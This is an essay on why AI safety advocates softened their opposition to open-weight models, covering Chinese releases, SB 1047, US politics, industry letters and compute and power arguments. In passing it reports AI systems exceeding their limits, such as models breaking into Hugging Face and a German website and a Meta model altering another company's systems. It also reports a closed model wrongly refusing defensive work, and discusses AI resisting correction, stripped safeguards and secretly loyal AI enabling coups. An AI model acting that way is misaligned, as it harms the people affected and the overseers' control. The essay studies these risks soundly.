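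In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI examined how companies with so much less computing could keep up. It doubted that they were inventing better methods faster than their richer rivals, or that copying published ideas could make up for a tenfold difference. Distillation, which here means training on the outputs of American models, looked more important. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch AI guessed, on patchy evidence, that distillation could cut the computing a developer needs several times over. If so, American companies could slow Chinese developers down by keeping their strongest models private or offering them only to selected customers.

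Kimi K3 is some evidence that this would not slow them much. Lambert thought distillation had made a relatively small contribution at most, and credited Moonshot's own engineering. Zvi called the model "somewhat distilled". Neither could inspect Moonshot's training data, so these are informed guesses.

Chips are the tighter constraint. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though Chinese developers have obtained some by smuggling or by renting computers abroad. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. Before K3 appeared, Interconnects also predicted that no open model would match Mythos in 2026, because the Chinese developers Lambert had spoken to were short of resources. After K3, Lambert thought the overall gap had roughly halved.

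The shortage also encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of announcing K3 because it didn't have enough computers to serve them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. American export controls may therefore make Chinese models take longer to reach a given ability, but also make their developers more likely to release the weights.

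Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing open-weight models, and infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials had good reasons to allow these releases, which put Chinese technology into use around the world, help startups attract money and staff, and undercut expensive American competitors.

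At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source. Lambert took the speech as a direct commitment to openness. Webster disagreed, because Xi also called for security, "controllability" and better protection against loss of control. Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims. He thought officials were unlikely to fear dissidents using open models, since the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He considered cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a change of policy.

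Companies also change course. Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed, and in April Epoch AI saw signs that it was moving towards closed releases. But in July the company announced that it would publish a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

If the Chinese releases stopped, the delay would probably grow, but it's hard to say by how much. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about 5 points lower on Epoch AI's index than a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. At 14 points a year, that gap is a little over four months. But the two scores are uncertain enough that the real difference could be close to zero, and American companies might publish stronger models without Chinese competition. Even so, an agreement between Washington and Beijing could make restraint considerably more valuable than it would be for either country alone.

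### Did the releases change minds?

Some of the softening, such as the consensus on marginal risk, came too early for R1 to explain. But open models were already catching up by then. In December 2024 DeepSeek's earlier model V3 scored 94.1 on the composite of tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for that period, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. So people could have argued in 2024 that somebody would publish open weights anyway. However, the most prominent publisher then was Meta, which American law could have restrained. R1 made it much clearer that such a law would leave a strong competitor free to publish.

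That could explain why proposals for national bans became rarer, and it fits Stephen Casper's remark in late 2025 that powerful open models were "inevitable". In September 2026, Hedlin went further in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He warned that if the United States abandoned open models, it would leave the field to Chinese ones with weaker safeguards, and he wanted the government to pay American developers to build safer alternatives. He also thought the two countries would agree on safety standards more easily if both had leading open models to regulate.

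Other people did not conclude from the same releases that restraint was pointless. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which appeared two months after R1, firmly opposes publishing the most dangerous models. In August 2026, after Kimi K3, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

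Lambert thinks heavy regulation would only delay the inevitable, but even he called it very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones catch up. He also wrote that publishing a model far ahead of all others would pose serious risks. His position and Toner's both allow a company to release a model when an equally capable one is already available elsewhere, but neither gives the company a reason to publish its best model.

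## Did American politics make opposition too costly?

Chinese releases gave people a reason to think that opposing open models was futile. American politics could have quietened safety groups for a different reason, if opposing open models meant losing allies, access to officials or laws they wanted. Because R1's release coincided with Donald Trump's return to office, the effects of the two influences in 2025 are hard to separate. But the political influence began earlier, with a bill in California.

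### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of very large models test them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's organisation. Wiener later limited the bill to models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. No open model had yet taken that many calculations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published that July, took about 4 × 10²⁵.

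Some of the bill's duties would have been much harder for an open developer to meet, although it didn't ban open weights. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of an early version, the bill covered disasters, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. This was a form of the marginal-risk test that the Stanford critics had asked for in December 2023. However, a capability counted even if it appeared only after fine-tuning. An open developer can't control who fine-tunes its model, as a closed developer can, so it would have had to anticipate what any stranger might do.

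Wiener amended the bill several times. Writing for the Action Fund, Nathan Calvin explained the last major round in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Earlier duty | Why it alarmed open developers | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | Nobody can shut down copies that others have downloaded | Covers only copies the developer controls |
| Meet the bill's requirements for fine-tuned models | Small developers who adapt a model might have to comply | No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million on computing for fine-tuning |
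| Give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Nobody can be sure how an altered model will behave | Take "reasonable care", a common standard in injury law |
| Answer for serious harm | An attacker might have managed without the model | Covers only harm the developer caused or "materially enabled" |

The $10 million rule gave more protection to people who adapt models than to the original publisher. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million (about $200 in the Llama 2 experiment), so the publisher would still have had to take reasonable care over copies altered this way. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy writer Dean Ball called the result "a kind of purgatory for open models" and wished the bill's supporters were more open about where it was heading. He had a point, since a duty of care over altered copies is hardest on developers who can't monitor them.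 Supporters could reply that the heavier burden reflects a real difference in risk.

Fortune (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, and that its critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. The AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that the bill would burden open-source developers and make people more reliant on proprietary systems. OpenAI also opposed the bill, although it kept its own leading models closed. Wiener adopted many of the amendments Anthropic proposed.

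Some of the opposition rested on errors. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reported a claim that developers would have to follow official guidance that didn't exist. The guidance did exist, and the bill didn't require anyone to follow it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee felt the need to assure open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no permanent "kill switch". Critics also attacked the sponsors' connections. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things".

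Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention open models. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and computing power, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Opponents nevertheless celebrated the veto in *A victory for innovation and open source*, and credited LeCun, Li, Tan and several investors, among others. Newsom may have had other reasons, but the ones he gave are no evidence that he vetoed the bill to defend open models.

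In a press release titled *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors promised to continue. The following year Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for harm done with altered copies of a model.

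This is the best-documented case of safety advocates asking for less after a political defeat. It happened mostly before Trump's return, so politics could have contributed to the early softening that preceded R1. But SB 53 was weaker for closed developers as well as open ones, and its supporters may simply have preferred a modest law to another veto.

### Pressure from Washington

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and suggested that when large companies ask for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules mainly benefit those companies. But he acknowledged some dangers, including authoritarian governments using stolen AI for military purposes and surveillance.

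The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, praised open models as valuable to startups, businesses with sensitive data and academic researchers. It argued that America needed leading open models because they could become global standards. The plan left each developer to decide whether to release a model's weights, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It also called for testing frontier models for national security risks, so a safety group could welcome much of the plan without taking a position on open weights.

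Governments made the clearest changes of wording after Vance's speech. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Safety groups also began to talk about security. In 2026 Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it saw as supporters of "AI security and accountability", according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

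Safety advocates could change their wording without changing their position. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks and his co-authors published a month after Vance's speech, argued in terms of deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation. That language would have appealed to the new administration. It also came naturally to his co-author Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security. Hendrycks had lost the fight over SB 1047 and watched Washington turn against safety regulation, but he still opposed releasing the most dangerous models.

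Safety groups also kept opposing the administration's allies on other issues. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* records that Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, publicly opposed the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

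Opposition did have consequences. That October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer explained why the company had sent legal demands for documents to Encode and other nonprofits. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, and the company found it suspicious that these groups had also objected to it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported both this explanation and a remark by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that Anthropic had positioned itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". Neither dispute was about open weights, but a small organisation could reasonably conclude that it had to avoid making many enemies.

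### Election spending

The industry also tried to make it politically risky to support safety regulation. In August 2025 its supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). The network started with about $100 million and campaigned for light regulation under one national law that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists among its biggest donors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

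Safety advocates raised money of their own for the 2026 elections, which suggests that their opponents' money had not frightened them into silence. By June, groups that Fortune (2026) classed as "pro-safety" had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by "pro-innovation" groups. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the primary, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

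After that, the industry's groups became more cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told him the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and feared for jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

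These campaigns were about safety plans for large developers and whether federal law should override state law. Open weights were not a central issue for either network. Safety advocates were therefore willing to oppose a well-funded group in public, but they chose to do so over other issues.

### The pressure partly reverses

By the summer of 2026, opponents of open models had powerful potential allies in Washington. Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models since the previous year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have barred American companies from dealing with them without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability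 for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both plans, but some of those officials had since left.

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in mid-July revived the idea. The president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

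Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which Moonshot denied, but they continued to defend American open models, so they were not objecting to openness itself. The safety community considers a dangerous model equally dangerous whichever country it comes from. The two groups could have supported the same restriction for different reasons.

### The letter of 24 July

Technology companies responded quickly. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft coordinated the letter and that 235 companies had signed it by early August. OpenAI eventually signed too.

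The signatories made familiar points about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but thought prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that attackers would use advanced AI anyway, so defenders needed models of similar ability, and that openness would let many more people find and fix faults. They also said that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

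An incident that month supported their point about defence. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model refused because its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking. The company then used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. This shows that defenders can benefit from open models, but it doesn't show that they benefit more than attackers do. A closed developer could also have solved this problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions.

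### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July it published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter, writing that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also agreed that governments should deal with improper distillation through targeted measures.

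He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors had made a similar argument in 2023.

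Anthropic's statement also explained why Amodei saw little point in banning American companies from using Chinese models. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the model's weights. His second fear was misuse and badly behaved models, and here he accepted that open weights could be riskier. But the ban would restrict only legitimate American businesses, and terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among them.

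He wanted three measures instead: tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would take place before release and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement.

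The statement left out what would happen to a model that failed. But in June Anthropic had proposed letting the government block the release of frontier models that fail independent tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Together, the two proposals would stop developers from publishing some weights, though neither bans open weights as a category.

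How many open models the tests would block depends on whether testers try to remove the safeguards. Suppose two models could both give dangerous help with a virus, and both have filters that block it. If testers examine each model as its developer supplies it, both pass. That is a poor measure of the open model's risk, because anyone can remove its filter after release. If testers first try to remove the filters, as an attacker would, the open model fails, while the closed one may still pass because its filter runs on the developer's servers. This test applies the same rule to both models but would block many more open ones, unless developers found safeguards that survive tampering. Amodei mentioned promising research on such safeguards and said that testing should settle whether they work.

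This is a new form of the old dispute over SB 1047. A developer can oppose a ban on open weights and still favour a rule that the most capable open models could rarely satisfy. That isn't dishonest if the models really are dangerous, but it means we can infer little from a developer's opposition to a ban about how many models it would allow.

The government's voluntary framework, reported in early August, covered closed models before release and said that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers had released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, partly credited the industry campaign for this outcome and thought the campaign had gone too far. Meta had disclosed that a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered another company's systems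 during a test. The next version would apparently escape review only because Meta planned to publish its weights.

AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that by late November the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had still not restricted the models or punished their developers. It had, however, introduced new rules against Chinese companies using advanced American chips remotely.

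### Who stood to gain

Almost every company in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and two of its large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were trying to depend on it less. Microsoft and Google sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, builds its product on other companies' models, and one of its executives openly hoped that Chinese models would bring prices down. Forlini (2026) concluded in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone weighing in had a business interest in preventing a ban.

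Anthropic and OpenAI, on the other hand, were losing business to cheap Chinese models while preparing to go public. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect his company from competition but said this had never been his goal. Chinese competition hurt OpenAI, but a government that decided which models companies could offer might hurt it too. Officials had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June, and OpenAI had needed to work closely with the government before releasing one of its own.

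The companies' private positions may have differed from their public ones. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. If those reports are right, they seem to conflict with Amodei's statement. He might have been lobbying only against distillation, and Just Security thought action against distillation could remove Anthropic's main open competitors without a general ban. Anthropic declined to comment to the Times, so outsiders can't tell whether that explains the difference.

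Researchers also had a stake in open models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, wrote that academics, himself included, cheered for open models because their research depended on them. He still thought there were serious arguments on both sides, and complained that self-interest was keeping people from discussing them.

### Did safety groups join in?

No major safety organisation is known to have backed a ban on Chinese open models that summer. Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to the safety community, came closest to the officials' concerns. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that Chinese developers' habit of releasing weights risked spreading dangerous abilities widely, but he doubted that sanctions would achieve much and preferred tighter controls on chips. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network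 recommended two bills to Hashim, one to stop Chinese companies renting American computing power and one to make chips report their location. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Hashim later called an agreement between Washington and Beijing the ultimate goal.

Others campaigned on different subjects. On 28 July, the day after Amodei's statement, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to pace the automation of AI research. Humans First, which Transformer describes as an AI safety group, held 142 protests against data centres across 42 states. Safety specialists mostly liked a new bill in Congress that would let the government suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, though no major group had yet endorsed it.

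At first sight, this is strong evidence against the political explanation. If safety groups had stayed quiet only because officials favoured open models, we would expect them to have spoken up once officials began to consider restrictions.

But it was a poor test, partly because only about 20 days passed between Kimi K3's announcement and the news that the White House framework would leave open models alone, and small organisations can take longer than that to agree a position. The proposals were also badly suited to the community's aims. A ban on American businesses using Kimi K3 would have done little to stop an attacker from downloading it, so someone who thought the weights should never have been released could consistently oppose the ban. A serious proposal to stop American developers from publishing dangerous models would be a better test, but the administration made none.

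### Fear, lost allies or persuasion

Politics could have softened the community's position in three ways, and each would leave different evidence. People who feared losing influence would keep their beliefs but stop voicing them. Groups worried about losing allies would avoid discussing open weights because the subject divided their supporters. People who had been persuaded would say that an argument had changed their minds.

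Scott Alexander said he wanted to save political capital, so at least one influential writer weighed the political consequences of speaking. He was describing only his own choice, though, and using limited influence carefully isn't the same as being afraid. Anthropic had more reason than most to be afraid, since the administration had already attacked it and interfered with its products. Yet it refused to sign a letter that nearly all its rivals had signed, and publicly disputed the letter's main safety claims.

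The loss of allies is plausible but harder to document. SB 1047 set the safety community against open-source developers and prominent academics who might have supported other safety measures. The amendments were partly an attempt to win them over. One moved a planned public computing service to the University of California, to support open-source and academic research. Two years later Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC opposed to Leading the Future, drew backers from trade unions as well as AI safety researchers. A campaign against open weights could easily split such a coalition, because many people who distrust large AI companies see open models as a check on them. There is no public evidence that anyone dropped the subject for this reason.

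Persuasion is the explanation with the least evidence. The changes to SB 1047's fine-tuning rules answered a fair objection, but legislators also make concessions to win votes. Amodei accepted many of the letter's points but insisted that his views had been consistent for years. The most striking change of mind in this part of the record was towards greater concern about open weights. Ball had criticised SB 1047 for its effect on open models and later helped draft the pro-open AI Action Plan. In July 2026, he wrote that the national security implications of distributing frontier open weights were becoming "simply too severe", unless somebody made a major technical breakthrough in safety.

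Better records might not show whether American politics deterred opposition to open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic reported spending a combined $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, but the disclosure forms list the subjects lobbyists raised, not what they asked for. Safety nonprofits that decided not to campaign had no reason to report that decision.

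## Did the community's view of the main danger change?

Some people may have stopped opposing open weights because they came to worry more about the leading AI companies. Someone who expects the worst outcomes to begin inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has less reason to oppose the release of weaker models by other companies, even if she doesn't think those models are harmless. She may think that only a few organisations have the enormous computing power needed to build dangerous AI, or that those organisations might misuse AI that nobody else has.

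### An algorithm that anyone could copy

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they planned to share its work with everyone. Sam Altman told an interviewer that many AIs in many hands could stop the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single, far more powerful AI that went wrong. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, republished.

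Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test his. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a big enough lead to take his time. Publishing the plans destroys that lead, because Dr. Amoral "downloads the plans, sticks them in his supercomputer", and switches the AI on.

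Alexander also thought progress might be abrupt. Once researchers understood the basic principles well enough to build an AI as clever as a cow, they might reach and then pass human intelligence just by simulating more neurons. An AI with a mistaken goal might then resist correction. He accepted that if progress were slow and AI easy to control, openness would prevent anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI, but he thought this benefit was too small to justify the risk.

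Other critics had similar fears. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* cited Alexander's essay and warned that sharing OpenAI's results would help create more competitors, some less committed to safety.

Alexander later corrected himself in a footnote on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He wrote that he and other early critics had not known about "compute, training, or scaling" (compute means computing power), so they had pictured an algorithm that could leak. He said that people who have a model's weights can use it "but not improve upon it".

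People on both sides of the early debate knew that hardware mattered, but they did not foresee that training a leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In Alexander's essay, Dr. Amoral needed a supercomputer. Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* answered that essay in March 2016, partly by saying that the first human-level AI would require computing resources on a certain scale. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, worried in a passage Willison quotes that open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware".

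On the 2015 view, publishing a model could determine who built the first superhuman AI. If compute is the barrier instead, publishing mostly determines who can use a model that the leading companies have already surpassed. That weakens one reason for keeping weights closed, but it doesn't reduce the risk of misuse, since a criminal only needs to use the model.

The phrase "not improve upon it" is also too strong. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 without building a new base model, and others who have the weights can retrain a model too. But they can't easily improve it faster than a company with many more chips.

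### Stopping the frontier without banning open weights

On 24 November 2026, danielms argued in the LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until nobody can contain them. The writer wants governments to stop frontier development, but says this doesn't require a ban on open weights, because current open models aren't intelligent enough to begin improving themselves and can't work for long enough. Smaller developers couldn't use them for this either, because research and training take too much compute. If compute is the barrier, governments could regulate the few companies that have enough of it.

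The writer discloses in the first line that they work for a company that serves open-weight models. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but none of the argument depends on private information.

The post cites a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced by early September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). It also claims that the gap between open models and the companies' internal ones is probably widening, whereas Hedlin wrote in September that the gap was narrowing. Both could be right, because Hedlin was comparing published models, and the best internal ones may be months ahead of anything the public can use. Internal models are the ones that matter for self-improvement.

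The argument has a weakness, though. If a law froze OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at their present level, the developers of open models would eventually pass them unless someone stopped those developers too. In their July 2026 statement of research priorities, Bengio and colleagues put open models 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the ability. Catching up might take longer than that without newer closed models to learn from. To keep open models from passing the frozen level, the law would have to apply to anyone who reached it, including in China. That would be much less than a ban on open weights, because people could still publish models below that level, but nobody could build or publish a stronger one.

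Few LessWrong readers had voted or commented on the post when it appeared, so it is weak evidence of the wider community's view. The July letter from AI company employees on pacing automated research is better evidence. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a few of Anthropic's founders but no chief executives, according to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026). Bengio and colleagues also made loss of control over automated frontier development a research priority, partly because companies now use AI to oversee other AI. But they listed the safety of open-weight models as a priority too, so concern about automated development had not replaced concern about open weights.

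Open models might even slow frontier development. Dean Ball complained in 2026 that they discourage the investment it needs. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for the best models. Someone who wants the leading companies to slow down might welcome the effect Ball described, but no prominent safety advocate seems to have given it as a reason for accepting open weights.

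### Could others catch up?

Compute is a weaker barrier if the amount needed keeps falling. Suppose a group has 1/R of the compute that a leading company used to train a model, and that better methods and cheaper chips divide the amount needed by g each year. The group can train an equally good model after

t = ln R ÷ ln g

years. If the group has a hundredth of the compute and the requirement falls to a third each year, it has to wait ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years. If automated research cut the requirement to a tenth each year, it would wait only two years. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why automated research matters even to people who can't afford to be at the frontier. A published model that is good at AI research could itself help them find cheaper methods.

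The group still wouldn't overtake the leader, which has more chips and could use the same methods. But if AI is dangerous at a certain level of ability, it will still be dangerous when the group reaches that level four years later. If the compute argument is right, there will be a delay, and its value depends on how the leading companies and everyone else use it.

Running a finished model also costs far less than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per processor, that comes to $140 an hour, which a criminal gang could afford, and storing the parameters less precisely would lower the cost.

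This matters for loss of control as well as misuse. If a closed model started to act against its developer's wishes, the developer could at least try to shut down the machines running it, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open model. Alexander accepts this, and wrote that no one can permanently align an open model (make it reliably act as people intend), because anyone can retrain it.

He nevertheless thinks the takeover risk from open models is limited, because closed models are about six months ahead. If the leading companies have aligned their own AI, that AI will have six months to warn people and help them prepare. If they haven't, the danger will already exist inside those companies. This is persuasive in both cases he describes, but less so in between. A company might keep a badly aligned model in check only through constant and expensive supervision. Six months later, someone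 could publish an equally capable model, and thousands of people would run it without supervision.

### The companies as a danger

In 2015 Alexander wasn't much worried that one company might control AI. He argued that Microsoft's rivals had overtaken it, that governments break up companies that grow too powerful, and that even a corporate takeover would be far better than extinction. "So Google takes over the world? Fine," he wrote. In 2026 he wrote that open weights might make the difference between people being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

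Others in the safety community had worried about concentration of power from the start. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that the community disagreed about openness and said many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and choose its values.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gave the fullest account of how that power might lead to a coup. They note that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that outperformed human experts could replace these people. A head of state might insist on military robots that put his orders above the law. A chief executive might have his company's AI systems make each new generation secretly loyal to him, and the army might then buy some of them. Or a few people might be the only ones with AI good enough to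 plan a coup, design new weapons or hack the army's machines.

Davidson and his co-authors think people could keep each other in check if everybody had the same abilities, but they expect access to become more concentrated. Rising costs will leave fewer companies at the frontier, and the first to automate its research may pull far ahead. Researchers at these companies now need the best models for their work, but once AI does that work, senior executives may be the only people with access.

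Efforts to prevent misuse could make this worse. If a company withholds its most dangerous capabilities from the public, its leaders may be the only people who have them. In 2023 this risk received less attention than the danger of terrorists getting the same capabilities.

A company can also hide what its systems do. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials kept quiet for weeks after learning that the company's agents had broken into a German website. The incident shows how much outsiders depend on a company to tell them what its systems are doing, though it had nothing to do with a coup.

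### Would open weights spread power?

Forethought wants companies to share AI capabilities with several independent groups and let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, but publishing weights is not among its main recommendations. Ideally, the public would have access to general planning and intellectual abilities. If that were too dangerous, Forethought would give access to many people inside the company, its auditors, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. It also wants strong security to keep unauthorised people away from models that lack safeguards. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so Forethought's reasoning supports wide access more than it supports open weights.

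The compute argument also counts against openness as a remedy for concentrated power. If people who hold the weights lack the chips to do much with them, they won't have much power over a company with an enormous supply. A citizen running one copy of a model as capable as a human expert would not be much of a check on a company running millions or even billions of copies, which Forethought expects an AI company could afford to do by 2030.

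The citizen would probably have an older model anyway. Today, an open model that is six months behind may be good enough to compete for customers. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now. Open models would then be least able to restrain the leading company when a coup was most feasible.

Open weights do protect people from lesser abuses. Once customers hold a model's weights, the company that made it can't raise the price, cut them off or change the model's behavior without their consent. Open weights also let smaller companies offer products that would otherwise depend on a competitor. These are good reasons to value openness, but they have more to do with Alexander's point about yeomen and serfs than with preventing a coup.

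Not everyone in the community wants power at the frontier dispersed, either. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause. If that fails, he wants companies that take safety seriously to be "as far in the lead as possible", so that they can stop together when they are close to superintelligence and use their lead for safety research. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this is functionally the same as a more openly domineering plan to race ahead because "we are the good guys". He thinks the San Francisco Bay Area's AI thinkers have shifted towards relying on small coalitions. Their dispute is about whether safety-minded companies should keep racing, but it shows that people who fear superintelligence disagree about whether a few companies should control it.

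In December, American agencies and several technology companies urged a rapid move to new cryptography. Zvi (2026) commented in *AI #197* that unexpected AI abilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead.

### Who gave these reasons?

Alexander is the clearest example of a changed view of the danger, on both compute and concentrated power, but he refrains from campaigning mainly to save political capital. Daniel Kokotajlo's silence depends on the leading closed systems being far stronger than open ones, which is close to the compute argument.

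Elizabeth Seger and Stephen Casper both named spreading power more widely as a leading benefit of open models, though only Seger is known to have changed her emphasis. Dario Amodei most fears a powerful authoritarian government, a danger that doesn't depend on published weights. But he denied having changed his mind, and he runs one of the companies that other people fear.

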